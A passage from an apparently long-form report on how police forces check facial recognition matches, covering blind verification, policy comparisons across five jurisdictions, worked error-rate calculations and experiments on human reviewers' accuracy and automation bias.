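The known sample causes a further difficulty, because the examiner must see it eventually. In *sequential unmasking*, which Dan Krane and colleagues proposed for DNA work in a 2008 letter of the same name, the examiner studies and records the evidence from the scene before seeing the suspect's sample. Under the original proposal, the examiner could still change the first record without limit, provided that each change was documented.

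Dror and colleagues thought this too lenient, since documenting a biased change doesn't remove the bias. Their version, *linear sequential unmasking*, restricts the changes. A laboratory might limit their number, or let examiners add features but not delete any. It might also ask examiners to state their confidence in each observation at the start, and require a blind review before anyone reverses an observation made with high confidence.

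In the shop case, the analyst would study the still before seeing any candidate. She writes that she is sure the left earlobe joins the cheek directly. The nose is blurred, so she marks its shape as uncertain. The candidate turns out to have a free-hanging earlobe. Without her earlier record, she could easily decide that the still was too blurred to show the lobe properly, but now she has to explain why she began to doubt the observation only when it conflicted with the candidate's face. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) offers a worksheet for using an expanded version of the method in real cases.

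### When the software has already ranked the faces

These methods assume that an examiner compares evidence from the scene with a sample from a suspect. A database search changes that comparison, and the changes matter as much for faces as for fingerprints.

Resemblance is less informative when the software found the candidate, as it was in the photo lineup in Dillon's case. It would tell police something new about a man they suspected because his phone was near the shop, but the software lists candidates because of their resemblance. The Office of the Inspector General observed that a search of a huge fingerprint database is "designed to find those prints most likely to confuse an examiner". Ken Smith, who spent 14 years on a board that investigated mistaken identifications, told the Office that he had seen 25 to 30 of them and that all but one involved a candidate from a computer search.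 His count can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many *correct* identifications began the same way, but it suggests that an examiner should demand a closer resemblance from a candidate found by the software than from a suspect whom police found by other means.

The software has also ranked the candidates before any person looks at them, so an analyst who sees the ranking is like a second checker who knows the first one's verdict. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, found that fingerprint examiners' false identifications came more often from the top of the list, even when the right print was further down. Scores affected the examiners less, although randomly assigned scores did sway the untrained volunteers in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*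 (2025).

Some fingerprint examiners have proposed removing the scores and shuffling the list. The ranking contains useful information, as the National Physical Laboratory's results showed, but the software has already used its measurements to choose who gets on the list, and a human check is valuable for what it adds to those measurements. The original order can stay in the record. Hiding the ranking gives a force a reason to separate the operator from the analyst, because the operator can hardly run the search without seeing it.

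The software also complicates the rule about recording the unknown image first. Most searches produce nothing useful, so taking full notes on every probe image would waste time. For fingerprints, the Office of the Inspector General suggested a compromise in which the examiner looks quickly through the candidates and, if one seems promising, sets it aside to finish describing the unknown print. But having glimpsed the candidate may influence the description. The FBI later told its examiners to document the unknown print before looking at any known one. Doing this for face searches takes less extra work, because someone already has to study the footage to choose a frame. That person can note the visible features before running the search.

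### What a second analyst adds

A simple calculation shows how much blind checking could be worth. Suppose each of two analysts wrongly accepts 20% of lookalikes. If their errors are independent, meaning that one analyst's mistake makes the other's no more likely, the share that passes both is

0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, or 4%.

Now suppose that the second analyst knows the first one's verdict and repeats 80% of the first one's errors. The share that passes both becomes

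0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16, or 16%.

A second analyst who doesn't know the first analyst's verdict catches four-fifths of the lookalikes that the first wrongly accepted, while one who knows the verdict catches one-fifth. The force pays for two analysts in both cases.

Blind checking also misses more real offenders. If two analysts each accept 85% of true matches independently, they both accept about 72% of them (0.85 × 0.85). If the second analyst tends to agree with the first, the pair loses fewer true matches, but it can't accept more than the 85% the first analyst accepted.

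The table applies these rates to the one-name candidate list from the first section, on which 45% of the faces were right. It starts with 1,000 such candidates and treats every wrong one as a lookalike. The last row adds a third blind analyst, who decides whenever the first two disagree.

| Who checks | Right candidates kept | Wrong candidates kept | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 450 | 550 | 45% |
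| One analyst | 383 | 110 | 78% |
| Two, the second knowing the first's verdict | 325 to 383 | 88 | 79–81% |
| Two, both blind | 325 | 22 | 94% |
| Two blind, with a third to settle disagreements | 423 | 57 | 88% |

On these assumptions, a second analyst who knows the first analyst's verdict improves the list by only one to three percentage points. The three-person arrangement both keeps more offenders and rejects more lookalikes than a single analyst. However, it lets through more than twice as many lookalikes as requiring two blind approvals.

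Real errors are less independent than this, because some pairs of faces look alike to nearly everyone. Suppose one lookalike in ten fools every analyst, and each analyst wrongly accepts one in nine of the rest. Each analyst's overall error rate is still 20%, but two blind analysts now both accept 11% of lookalikes instead of 4%. Requiring a third to agree would only reduce this to about 10%, and adding more analysts would barely help, because the pictures themselves cause the remaining errors.

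The size of this effect for police face searches is uncertain. For fingerprints, Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) attribute differences in examiners' conclusions partly to the images and partly to the examiners, which suggests that some images are harder for everybody. In Mayfield's case, four experienced examiners made the same wrong identification, but all except Green knew that a colleague had already made it, so we can't tell from the case how much of their agreement came from the prints.

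Two analysts can also make the same error because both relied on the same software score, even if neither knows the other's verdict. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, found that people often failed to correct a system's mistakes, even on pairs of faces that humans usually judge well. Hiding each analyst's verdict from the other therefore doesn't make their judgments independent unless the score is also hidden from both.

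### Could more checking make matters worse?

When several people check a result, each may rely on the others. The first analyst may expect the second to catch any mistake, while the second trusts the first and the investigating officer trusts both. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to feel less responsible when other people could act. Something similar happened in Mayfield's case, when the unit chief looked over his colleagues' results and agreed without doing a complete examination himself.

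People who expect a check may also become more careful, because they don't want a colleague to find their mistakes. The unit chief told the Office of the Inspector General that since taking over in 2001, he had not had to settle any disagreements between an examiner and a verifier in thousands of identifications. The inspector general thought the initial examiners might have been cautious, or the verifiers might not have been screening out much.

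Blind checking helps because the second analyst can't rely on the first's verdict, although they still know that other people are involved. Keeping separate records also helps, because a force can then send each analyst test cases with known answers to see who is making the errors, and can track how often the analysts disagree. At the rates in the calculation, a blind second analyst would reject at least 15% of what the first accepted. Better analysts or easier pictures would lower that figure, but a unit that almost never records a disagreement should find out why.

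How examiners resolve disagreements also matters. The Office of the Inspector General worried that the FBI's process could let one examiner persuade the other to agree, and recommended that new examiners start again. The FBI kept the discussions between the original two. By 2011, however, every examiner the Office interviewed had been involved in at least a few disagreements, and they said they felt free to disagree. The examiners were describing their own workplace, but their accounts differed markedly from what the unit chief had reported earlier.

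Another objection is that an analyst's approval makes a weak lead look certified. An officer who hears "two trained examiners confirmed the match" may see less need to investigate than one who hears "the software suggested this man". The FBI's own language had this problem when Green approved a description of his conclusion as a "100% identification" for the affidavit that supported Mayfield's arrest.

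One safeguard is to limit what analysts may report. They can list the features that agree and differ, explain what the image is too poor to show, and say whether the second analyst worked blind. They can also report any disagreement between them. The 2011 review found that the FBI did not do this in its reports to the agencies that had sent in the prints. But careful wording does not always prevent mistakes, and Robert Williams was arrested despite the warning on the state police's sheet.

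A firmer answer is to refuse to count the analysts' approval as independent corroboration, because however many of them agree, they have all looked at the same two faces. Even in the table's favourable case, one in 16 approved candidates is the wrong person. The investigating officer therefore has to look at everything the analysts were not allowed to see.

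## How do police forces divide the work today?

Police in New York City, Detroit, Indiana, the Canadian region of Peel, and England and Wales all have a trained person review the software's candidate matches before an investigating officer acts on one. In the four North American places, a second specialist normally reviews them, while in England and Wales the investigating officer does the second review. None of their published rules requires the second reviewer to work without knowing the first reviewer's conclusion.

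The New York Police Department has a dedicated facial recognition unit. Under its policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), a detective sends the unit one or more pictures and a case number. A "facial recognition investigator" picks the probe image, runs the search and compares the candidates by eye. Colleagues then review any possible match, and a supervisor approves or rejects it.

In Detroit, the Crime Intelligence Unit runs the searches. If an examiner finds a lead, a second examiner and a supervisor must also approve it. These rules are in a directive that is part of the settlement with Robert Williams, set out in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). The directive allows searches only for homicide, robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault and first-degree home invasion. The shop theft for which police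 arrested Williams would probably not qualify today, but the carjacking in Woodruff's case would.

Police in England and Wales divide the work among fewer people. According to the Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition*, a trained operator assesses the results from the Police National Database and passes a confirmed match to the investigating officer, who checks its accuracy alongside the other evidence. Forces can add their own rules, but some have no local policy. Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations* reports that the data protection regulator found no policy or defined roles at Greater Manchester Police for using the database.

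The Peel Regional Police's *Use of the Facial Recognition System* (2024) lists duties by role, from the uniformed officer who collects the picture to the director of information technology. An analyst in the force's forensic unit runs the search and compares the faces, and another analyst reviews the result. The Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center's *Face Recognition Policy* (2026) covers a state office that analyses and shares intelligence for many agencies, so the detective trying to identify someone usually works for a different organisation from the one that runs the search.

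In the table, "not stated" means that these forces' published rules on searching and checking leave the point open. Local practice or training may settle it.

| | New York | Detroit | England and Wales | Peel | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who searches and compares | Face unit investigator | Intelligence unit examiner | Trained database operator | Forensic unit analyst | Fusion centre analyst |
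| Case facts open to that person | Case number and purpose; possibly a background check | Crime and the person's suspected role | Not stated | Details in the officer's request | Reason for request; case details after peer review |
| Who sees the similarity scores | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Second look | Colleagues, then supervisor | Second examiner, then supervisor | Investigating officer | Second analyst | Peer reviewer (recommended) |
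| Is it blind? | Not stated | Not stated, but happens only after a lead | No, the officer receives a confirmed match | Not stated | No, the reviewer receives the first results |
| If they disagree | Supervisor orders further work | No lead without all three signatures | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Candidates passed on | Not stated | Form has room for one | Not stated | One or more, no stated limit | One or more, no stated limit |
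| What the report must say | Probe image; match is not probable cause; investigate further | Lead only; edits to the picture; candidate's other photographs | Not stated | Not stated | Lead only, not a positive identification |

### What the analyst knows about the case

A Detroit examiner has to learn something about the case to decide whether the rules permit a search. She first fills in a vetting form with the crime, the quality of the picture and the probable role of the person in it. She must refuse the search if the picture is unsuitable or if there is no reasonable suspicion that the person had a role in the crime. This protects people who merely happened to be on camera. Slides from the Detroit Police Department (2024) show that the same examiner then loads the picture, runs the search and compares the faces. By then she knows she is looking for, say, a suspected robber in a gallery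 of arrest photographs.

Detroit could keep the vetting and still hide most of this from whoever compares the faces. Each lead already needs two examiners, so one could vet the request and run the search while the other compared the candidates without reading the form. The Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition & License Plate Readers* (2025), a presentation to the city's police commissioners, reports 102 searches in 2023 and 27 in 2024. The extra work would be small, since at the 2024 rate examiners would need to split the work this way about twice a month.

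The NYPD's rules are unclear about when the detective must run a background check on the candidate. The definition of a possible match puts the check after the peer review, but the step-by-step account puts it before. If the step-by-step account is right, colleagues who review the faces may already know that the candidate lives near the scene or has a conviction for the same offence.

Either way, the background check comes before the supervisor's approval, so police could count the same fact twice. Suppose a detective learns that the candidate lives two streets from the shop, and this helps persuade the supervisor to approve a doubtful match. The detective then writes that the face unit approved the match and that the suspect lives nearby. A prosecutor would treat these as two separate pieces of evidence, although the address had already influenced the approval. The policy doesn't require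 the report to record what the reviewers knew, so the prosecutor would have no easy way to find out.

Indiana uses a safer order. Its analysts compare the faces and get a peer reviewer's agreement before checking the potential match against known details of the case. The details can then rule out a candidate, but they can't lead an analyst to see a false resemblance. A check like this might have helped Dillon and Lipps, who both lived hundreds of miles from the crimes. The arrangement still depends on analysts' self-discipline, because the centre's rules don't forbid them from reading the case details at the start. A detective who knows that the centre has checked the facts may also feel less need to check them.

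No force's rules specify who may see the similarity scores. Peel Regional Police define a face search as one that produces candidates "ranked by computer-evaluated similarity score", so their analysts presumably see at least the ranking. Where a force already has two analysts on a case, the one who ran the search could hide the ranking from the other.

### The second look

In England and Wales, the investigating officer, who knows most about the case, makes the second comparison. The officer may notice that the candidate is too tall or was in prison at the time, but will find it hard to judge the faces afresh, because a trained operator has already confirmed the match and the officer may badly want it to be right. Biometric Update's account of the 2026 inspection adds that guidance and training exist mostly for the database's operators, so the officer may be checking the work of someone with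 more training.

The Home Office presents the operator's check and the officer's check as safeguards against the algorithm's known bias towards returning wrong candidates from some demographic groups. The checks probably remove some of those candidates. But the officer knows the operator's verdict, so a force that treats the two checks as independent will overestimate how much protection they give.

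Detroit's three signatures appear to be the strictest check of the five. Their value depends on what each person knows when signing. Take the illustrative rate used earlier for blind checking, at which one analyst wrongly accepts 20% of lookalikes. If three people judged independently at that rate, the share of lookalikes that collected all three signatures would be

0.20 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

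If each later person instead repeated 80% of the mistakes that reached them, the share would be

0.20 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.128, or 12.8%.

That is sixteen times as many wrong leads from the same number of signatures. Detroit's procedure seems closer to the second calculation, because the first examiner asks for another opinion only after finding a lead, which the directive requires the examiner to "corroborate". It is unclear whether the supervisor compares the faces or just confirms that the examiners followed the rules. If the supervisor only checks that the rules were followed, the third signature would do almost nothing to catch a wrong match.

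Detroit's directive calls for agreement from "at least one other examiner". Read literally, this would let an examiner ask a third examiner if the second refused, although a refusal should end the matter. The FBI had the same gap before it reformed its fingerprint checks. Recording every refusal would discourage examiners from asking colleagues until one agrees.

Peel's directive defines verification as a "review and independent analysis of the conclusion" by a qualified colleague. It is hard to analyse a conclusion without knowing it, so the review can't be blind. The first analyst must note who did the review, but the directive doesn't require either analyst to record their reasons. Indiana's peer reviewer receives the probe image and the first analyst's results. The centre says analysts "should" submit likely candidates for review, which is weaker than its rule that they "shall" compare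 images in line with their training.

New York has the most explicit rule on disagreement, but it is ambiguous. If opinions differ, the supervisor tells staff to "continue investigation for a possible match candidate", which could mean returning to the disputed face or moving on to another one. Staff who return to the disputed face could argue each other into agreement, while those who move on could make a mistake with each new lookalike.

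To see how quickly that adds up, suppose that two blind analysts wrongly pass 4% of lookalikes, as in the earlier calculation, and that they examine five lookalikes in turn. The chance that they pass at least one is

1 − 0.96⁵ ≈ 0.18, or 18%.

If the second analyst knows the first one's verdict, the pair wrongly passes 16% of lookalikes, and the chance over five becomes

1 − 0.84⁵ ≈ 0.58, or 58%.

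The real figures should be lower, since faces further down a ranked list are usually easier to reject. But an analyst who is accurate on each pair of faces can produce many wrong leads by comparing enough pairs. None of the five forces' rules limits how many candidates an analyst may examine, though the software's settings might.

Detroit's 129 searches in 2023 and 2024 produced 55 possible matches, a rate of 43%, compared with 1.5% for Police Scotland's searches of the national database. Detroit accepts requests only for a few serious crimes and rejects unsuitable pictures before searching, which probably accounts for some of the difference. The two forces also search different galleries, and their examiners may differ in how willing they are to call something a possible match. We can't tell which explanation matters most, because nobody has reported how many of the 55 were right or how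 many leads the second examiner turned down.

### What reaches the investigating officer

An analyst deciding how many candidates to pass on faces a trade-off. If the picture shows one offender and the officer receives two names, at least one of those people is innocent. Peel's directive tells officers to investigate every candidate in the report, with methods that include interviews, background checks and phone data, so each extra name puts another person under suspicion. But a single name looks much more like an identification than three names do, because an officer with three suspects for one theft knows there is still work to do.

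The model policy that Georgetown University researchers published in 2016 required peer review and capped the number of images returned at two. Detroit's form has space for one candidate, although its directive elsewhere describes returning "the most likely candidates". Peel and Indiana refer to potential candidates or leads in the plural and set no maximum. Under Indiana's policy, the requesting agency doesn't receive the faces the analyst examined in an unsuccessful search, so a detective can't choose one that the analyst rejected.

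Detroit requires the fullest report, and several of its requirements address problems in Robert Williams's case, such as the unexplained match to his expired licence photograph. The unit must now disclose the date of the candidate's photograph, how many other photographs of that person the database holds, and their dates. An officer can then ask why the software matched an old picture rather than a recent one. The directive doesn't require the report to list where the other pictures ranked, which would make the answer easier to find.

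The form has no space for a similarity score, so an officer has nothing like Dillon's "93% match" to copy into a warrant request. It has a box for the number of images the search produced. It also has boxes for the candidate's address and whether he has been in custody, and these details could expose an obvious problem before anyone makes an arrest. The form carries a printed warning that a result "will always be false" if the suspect has no photograph in the database.

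Detroit's unit must identify features of the picture that make the result less reliable, such as poor light or a partly hidden face, but it may record them in either the lead report or the vetting form. Only the lead report has to accompany a warrant request. A judge could therefore see the picture and read a general caution about poor pictures without reading what the examiner thought was wrong with this one.

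New York's report must include the probe image and a notice that a possible match does not by itself establish probable cause. The report does not have to list differences between the faces or mention that a reviewer disagreed. The NYPD's policy limits editing to cropping, rotating and correcting the brightness, which rules out the pasted eyes and chins that Garvie described. Peel's rules on images are less consistent. One part of the directive limits probe images to photographs and video stills, while another allows officers to submit composite drawings.

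Peel sensibly requires the officer to email the face unit afterwards with the results of the information it supplied, so analysts can learn whether their leads were useful. To measure accuracy, the unit would also need to know how the case ended. An early email about Robert Williams, who was wrongly arrested, would have reported an arrest and counted as a success.

### Searching for another agency

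Some agencies that run searches for others can only attach a warning to the leads they send. Indiana's policy includes a warning to outside agencies, in capitals, that a result "IS NOT TO BE CONSIDERED A POSITIVE IDENTIFICATION OF ANY SUBJECT". The requesting agency must give its contact details and a lawful reason for the search, and the Indiana centre that runs the search then returns any leads. The centre's rules for outside requests include no step for finding out whether the agency looked for other evidence before it arrested anyone.

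Detroit asks for more when it runs searches for other agencies. The other agency must sign a formal agreement in advance and acknowledge that the result is only a lead. If Detroit finds that an agency has broken the directive, it must suspend all of that agency's face search requests until the agency complies. This gives the searching force some influence over a decision it doesn't make. In Dillon's case, the Jacksonville sheriff could have used a rule like this against the department that sought the warrant. But it would have helped only later suspects, and only if somebody had told the sheriff about the arrest.

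Peel Regional Police send outside agencies an information package explaining what the force expects of them. New York's police department documents outside requests and handles them under its own policy. A detective there who wants to search pictures beyond the department's arrest and parole photographs needs approval from its three most senior officials for such matters, including the chief of detectives. If followed, that rule should prevent the kind of detour through another agency that the Legal Aid Society alleges.

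### Detroit's second set of signatures

Since 2019, Detroit's police have gradually moved their main safeguard later in the process. The Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition* (2019) required written approval from a second examiner and a supervisor. Police arrested Woodruff under that system in February 2023. The department's *Facial Recognition* (2023), issued six months later, also requires an investigator to get written approval from two commanding officers before making an arrest or requesting a warrant based on a face search lead.

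The 2024 directive kept this rule and also required independent evidence beyond the lead and a photo lineup. The last page of the lead report has boxes for the further investigation police have done and spaces for the two senior officers to approve or deny the request. The form specifies whose signatures the investigator needs, so a stand-in like the timekeeping sergeant in Robert Williams's case shouldn't be enough.

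These commanders are less independent than a blind analyst would be, and they may be under more pressure to solve cases than anyone else in the process. But they can consider facts that have no place in a comparison of two faces, such as where the suspect lives, and they put their names to the decision. They also have reason to be careful because the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan can enforce the settlement for four years from June 2024. During that time, the city has agreed not to propose reducing the number of supervisors whose approval is required.

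Detroit police told the commissioners in 2025 that they had worked with the ACLU to develop the policy. They had, but the ACLU was representing a man who was suing the department. Some forces may accept such restrictions voluntarily, but Detroit's experience doesn't show that they will.

### Job titles and training

Titles for the people who compare faces vary from place to place and can be misleading. The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, which publishes guidance on comparing faces, distinguishes three tasks in its glossary (version 3.0, October 2022). An *assessment* is a quick comparison of the kind made at a checkpoint or by officers in the field. A *review* compares images to produce leads or intelligence, and includes looking through a candidate list. An *examination* is a formal and systematic comparison, often for forensic purposes. The Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center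 attaches this glossary to its policy.

By these definitions, most of the work in a police face search is review. But Detroit calls the people who do it examiners, and Indiana's policy says that analysts examine the candidates. An officer who hears that "two examiners" agreed may assume they did the kind of work that supports expert testimony. The glossary similarly distinguishes an investigative lead report, which helps police do their jobs, from a forensic report, which helps a judge or jury.

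Peel asks its analysts for something closer to an examination, using a method called ACE-V (analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification). The analyst decides whether the picture is good enough to use, looks for similarities and differences, and then judges how much they matter. A qualified colleague verifies the conclusion. Fingerprint examiners use the same sequence, so by itself it offers no special protection against the errors in Mayfield's case.

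Training should match the task, and investigating officers need it too. Detroit's examiners learn face comparison from the FBI. Under the settlement, the city must also teach detectives how a search works, what makes a picture unreliable and how to read the lead report. A trained examiner must teach the lessons and cover studies finding that the technology is less accurate for people with darker skin. This matters in Detroit, where 122 of the 129 probe images in 2023 and 2024 showed Black people. Detroit and Peel both require officers to complete facial recognition training before they request a search, so the person receiving the lead should know what it means.

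New York also requires training for its face unit and removes access from officers who move to other duties. But completing a course doesn't show how accurately someone compares faces. The working group's glossary describes mentorship that includes evaluating trainees' skills and supervising their casework. Neither Detroit's directive nor Peel's requires analysts to pass a test on pairs of faces with known answers, which would be the most direct way to measure their accuracy.

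## Do human checkers catch the software's mistakes?

When untrained people compare two sharp pictures, they catch most of the software's mistakes but accept about a tenth to a quarter of the wrong faces. They do much worse with blurred pictures or candidate lists. Face-comparison specialists do better but still make many errors.

A checker may accept a wrong face because the two people look alike, or because the software has already labelled them a match. Hiding the software's result won't help a checker who can't tell the faces apart, so it matters which cause an experiment measures.

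### Lookalikes chosen by software

In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained volunteers the mistakes of four commercial face recognition algorithms. They took passport-style pictures of about 2,000 people, found pairs of different people whom the algorithms scored as alike, and sorted these pairs into three bands by the strictest threshold each pair would pass. The most lenient band covered false match rates between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, and the strictest covered those between one in 100,000 and one in a million.

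Each volunteer judged 12 pairs from one algorithm, without a time limit. Nine pairs showed different people, and the researchers had chosen almost all of them as the most similar in their band. The other three showed the same person twice. Volunteers rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from absolutely certain that the people were different to absolutely certain that they were the same.

The checkers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the software's false matches in the most lenient band of settings and 21% in the strictest. These figures count "I am not sure" as catching the mistake, so the error rates would be higher in a force that passes uncertain matches on to the investigating officer.

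The volunteers never saw the algorithm's score or verdict, so automation bias can't explain their errors. A strict threshold removes the mistakes that are easy to spot and leaves pairs that people also find hard to tell apart.

That is not a reason to loosen the threshold. Out of ten million comparisons between different people, about 9,000 would fall in the most lenient band and 90 in the strictest. If the volunteers' error rates applied to all of them, the number of wrong faces that got past the human check would be

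9,000 × 0.085 = 765 in the most lenient band, and

90 × 0.21 ≈ 19 in the strictest.

A stricter threshold still leaves far fewer wrong leads, but a force that adopts one shouldn't expect its analysts to catch the same share of mistakes as before.

The algorithm mattered too. In the strictest band, volunteers accepted nearly twice as many false matches from one algorithm as from another, although all four were about equally accurate on their own. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that buyers consider how well people can catch an algorithm's errors. That's sensible, but the comparison used three pairs of faces per algorithm in each band, so one exceptional pair of lookalikes could account for much of the difference.

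The volunteers also recognised only 67% of the pairs that showed the same person. The earlier calculation about second analysts used acceptance rates of 20% for lookalikes and 85% for true matches. The 20% looks about right for untrained people at strict settings, but the 85% looks too high. At 67%, two blind analysts who had to agree would keep only 45% of the right candidates. The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because three-quarters of the pairs showed different people and the volunteers may have got used to answering "different".

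Police searches probably produce lookalikes that are harder to tell apart than those in the study. The researchers expect people to do worse on false matches beyond the one-in-a-million threshold, but their collection was too small to supply enough of them. The British national database holds about 7,000 times as many pictures.

### Blurred pictures

Surveillance stills are also much less clear than passport photographs. Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025), in *Peepers & Pixels*, asked 100 untrained students and university employees to compare clear arrest photographs with pictures of reduced resolution. According to American forensic guidance, face recognition systems typically work better with 64 to 128 pixels between the pupils. The reduced pictures had 30 or fewer. The researchers also ran the same 320 pairs through a face recognition algorithm.

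| Pixels between the pupils | People's accuracy | People's average certainty | Algorithm's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

The volunteers' accuracy fell by almost half, while their certainty hardly changed until the last step. (Accuracy could drop below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because volunteers could also answer "unsure", which was never correct.) An investigating officer therefore learns little from a checker's confidence about a blurred still.

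The algorithm was far more accurate than the people from 30 pixels down to 10. If these volunteers had had the final say, they would have overturned many more right answers than wrong ones. However, the algorithm was only comparing pairs of faces, not searching millions. At 5 pixels, neither the people nor the algorithm was useful, and it would be sensible to refuse the search.

Even experts are less accurate when pictures lack detail. Merino and colleagues summarise an experiment by Norell and colleagues in which trained forensic experts compared studio photographs with surveillance pictures. Their accuracy fell from 94–99% on the best pictures to 45–54% on the worst.

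Even meeting the suspect may help less than one would expect. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Davis and Valentine in which people compared CCTV footage with somebody in the same room. They missed the match 22% of the time and matched the wrong person 17% of the time. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers who compared photo cards with the people carrying them accepted 14% of the "fraudulent" photographs. Detectives could see the difference when Robert Williams held the still beside his face, but an innocent person can't rely on officers noticing.

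### Choosing from a candidate list

In a police search, the analyst usually has to pick one face from a list or reject them all. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, gave this task to staff of the Australian Passport Office, who use such lists to look for identity fraud. The software searched more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight most similar to an applicant. In half the lists, the researchers replaced one of these faces with an older photograph of the applicant. They shuffled the faces so that the software's ranking couldn't guide the staff, and allowed 18 seconds per list.

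Untrained people gave the right answer on 47.6% of the lists. The 24 passport officers whose jobs included checking such lists did no better, at 48.1%. Someone who answered "none of them" every time would have scored 50%, but without finding any applicants. Seven specialist facial examiners scored 69.1%.

The specialists missed the right person about as often as everyone else. They did better because they picked fewer wrong faces, which matters more for preventing wrongful arrests. There were only seven specialists, so the size of their advantage is uncertain. Some of it may come from natural ability, since individual officers in the two groups scored from 20% to 85% and their years of service made no difference.

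The test may have been harder than a police search in some ways. The adults' two photographs were almost ten years apart on average, and some applicants were children, whose faces change quickly. The software came from Cognitec, whose algorithms search the British national database, but it is more than a decade old, and newer versions may return lookalikes that are even harder to reject.

A list of eight candidates is short. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) describes a study in which Heyer and colleagues gave working face examiners in the Australian government lists of 10, 50 or 100 candidates. With longer lists, the examiners picked more wrong faces and found fewer right ones. But a shorter list is more likely to leave out the offender.

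The analyst in Robert Williams's case had far more faces to look through. The Michigan State Police system ran two algorithms, and Merino and colleagues report that each returned 243 candidates. Williams's expired licence photograph came ninth on one list and did not appear on the other. The analyst passed over eight faces that the software had ranked higher, so he or she doesn't seem to have trusted the software blindly. But anyone who searches 486 pictures for a resemblance has a good chance of finding a persuasive one. Williams's absence from the other list was a weak reason for doubt, because that algorithm dated from 2011.

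### How far does a verdict sway people?

To measure automation bias, researchers need to show people the same faces with and without the software's verdict. Fysh and Bindemann did an early version of this experiment in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018). They labelled pairs of faces with the verdicts of a made-up algorithm. The labels were right for 60% of the pairs, wrong for 20% and inconclusive for the rest. People were more accurate when the label was right and less accurate when it was wrong, even though the researchers had asked them to ignore it.

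Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested the idea again with 376 volunteers and 12 difficult pairs of faces. Some volunteers saw no label. The others saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", and believed the label came from a computer or from another human. Each pair carried one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the other half, so the researchers could separate the effect of the label from the effect of the faces.

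The labels changed how much resemblance volunteers required before answering "same person", but did not make them any worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones. In a borderline case, a label could move a volunteer's answer one step along the scale, for example from "I am not sure" to "somewhat certain" that the pictures showed the same person.

Curley and colleagues ran an experiment closer to one police colleague checking another's work. They recruited 195 people online and showed them five-second videos of a man walking down a corridor. After each video, they told participants that a super recogniser had matched the man to the next photograph, had ruled out a match, or had not seen the pictures. The participants then saw the photograph and decided for themselves. Unlike the volunteers in the 2020 experiment, they had to remember the face, but the results were similar. The table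 shows their average scores as percentages.

| | No verdict | Verdict "match" | Verdict "no match" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong faces accepted, Howard and colleagues | 19% | 25% | 17% |
| Wrong faces accepted, Curley and colleagues | 21% | 24% | 17% |
| Right faces accepted, Howard and colleagues | 70% | 72% | 66% |
| Right faces accepted, Curley and colleagues | 82% | 84% | 76% |

In both experiments, people accepted more wrong faces after a "match" verdict than after a "no match" verdict. But a force deciding whether to hide a colleague's approval from the checker needs to compare "match" with no verdict, and the evidence for that difference is weaker. In the 2025 experiment, it was small enough to be due to chance. In the 2020 experiment, it was larger, at six percentage points, but the main test compared "match" with "no match".

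These effects are much smaller than the one in the earlier calculation, which assumed that a second analyst who knows the first one's verdict repeats 80% of the first one's errors. Suppose instead that the figures from Howard and colleagues applied to two analysts, and that the same lookalikes did not fool both. If the second analyst worked blind, the share of lookalikes that passed both would be

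0.19 × 0.19 ≈ 0.036, or 3.6%.

If the second analyst had seen the first one's "match", it would be

0.19 × 0.25 ≈ 0.048, or 4.8%.

So checkers who knew the verdict would let through about a third more lookalikes, not four times as many. On this evidence, blind checking is worth having but may help less than its supporters hope.

There are reasons to expect a larger effect in police work, though. The labels in the 2020 experiment were wrong about as often as they were right, whereas an analyst's colleagues and software are usually reliable. The volunteers didn't have to contradict anyone they knew, and they could take as long as they liked, with no detective waiting for an answer. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) found that people rely more on the software when they are short of time. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence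 of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that the software had a stronger influence when masks covered part of the faces. A baseball cap in a surveillance still may have the same effect.

Labels swayed volunteers about equally whether they thought the source was a computer or a person, even though they said they distrusted other people's identifications more often than a computer's (18% against 8%). A force that hides the similarity score but tells the second analyst what a colleague decided has therefore removed only one of two influences on that analyst's judgement.

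The difficulty of the faces affected these lay volunteers' errors more than the verdict did. In the 2026 experiment, the share of wrong faces they accepted was about 12 percentage points higher in the strictest band than in the lenient one. Seeing "match" instead of no verdict raised that share by three to six points. A force with a limited budget might prevent more errors by refusing poor pictures than by redesigning its forms to hide a colleague's opinion.

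### Rankings, scores and criminal records

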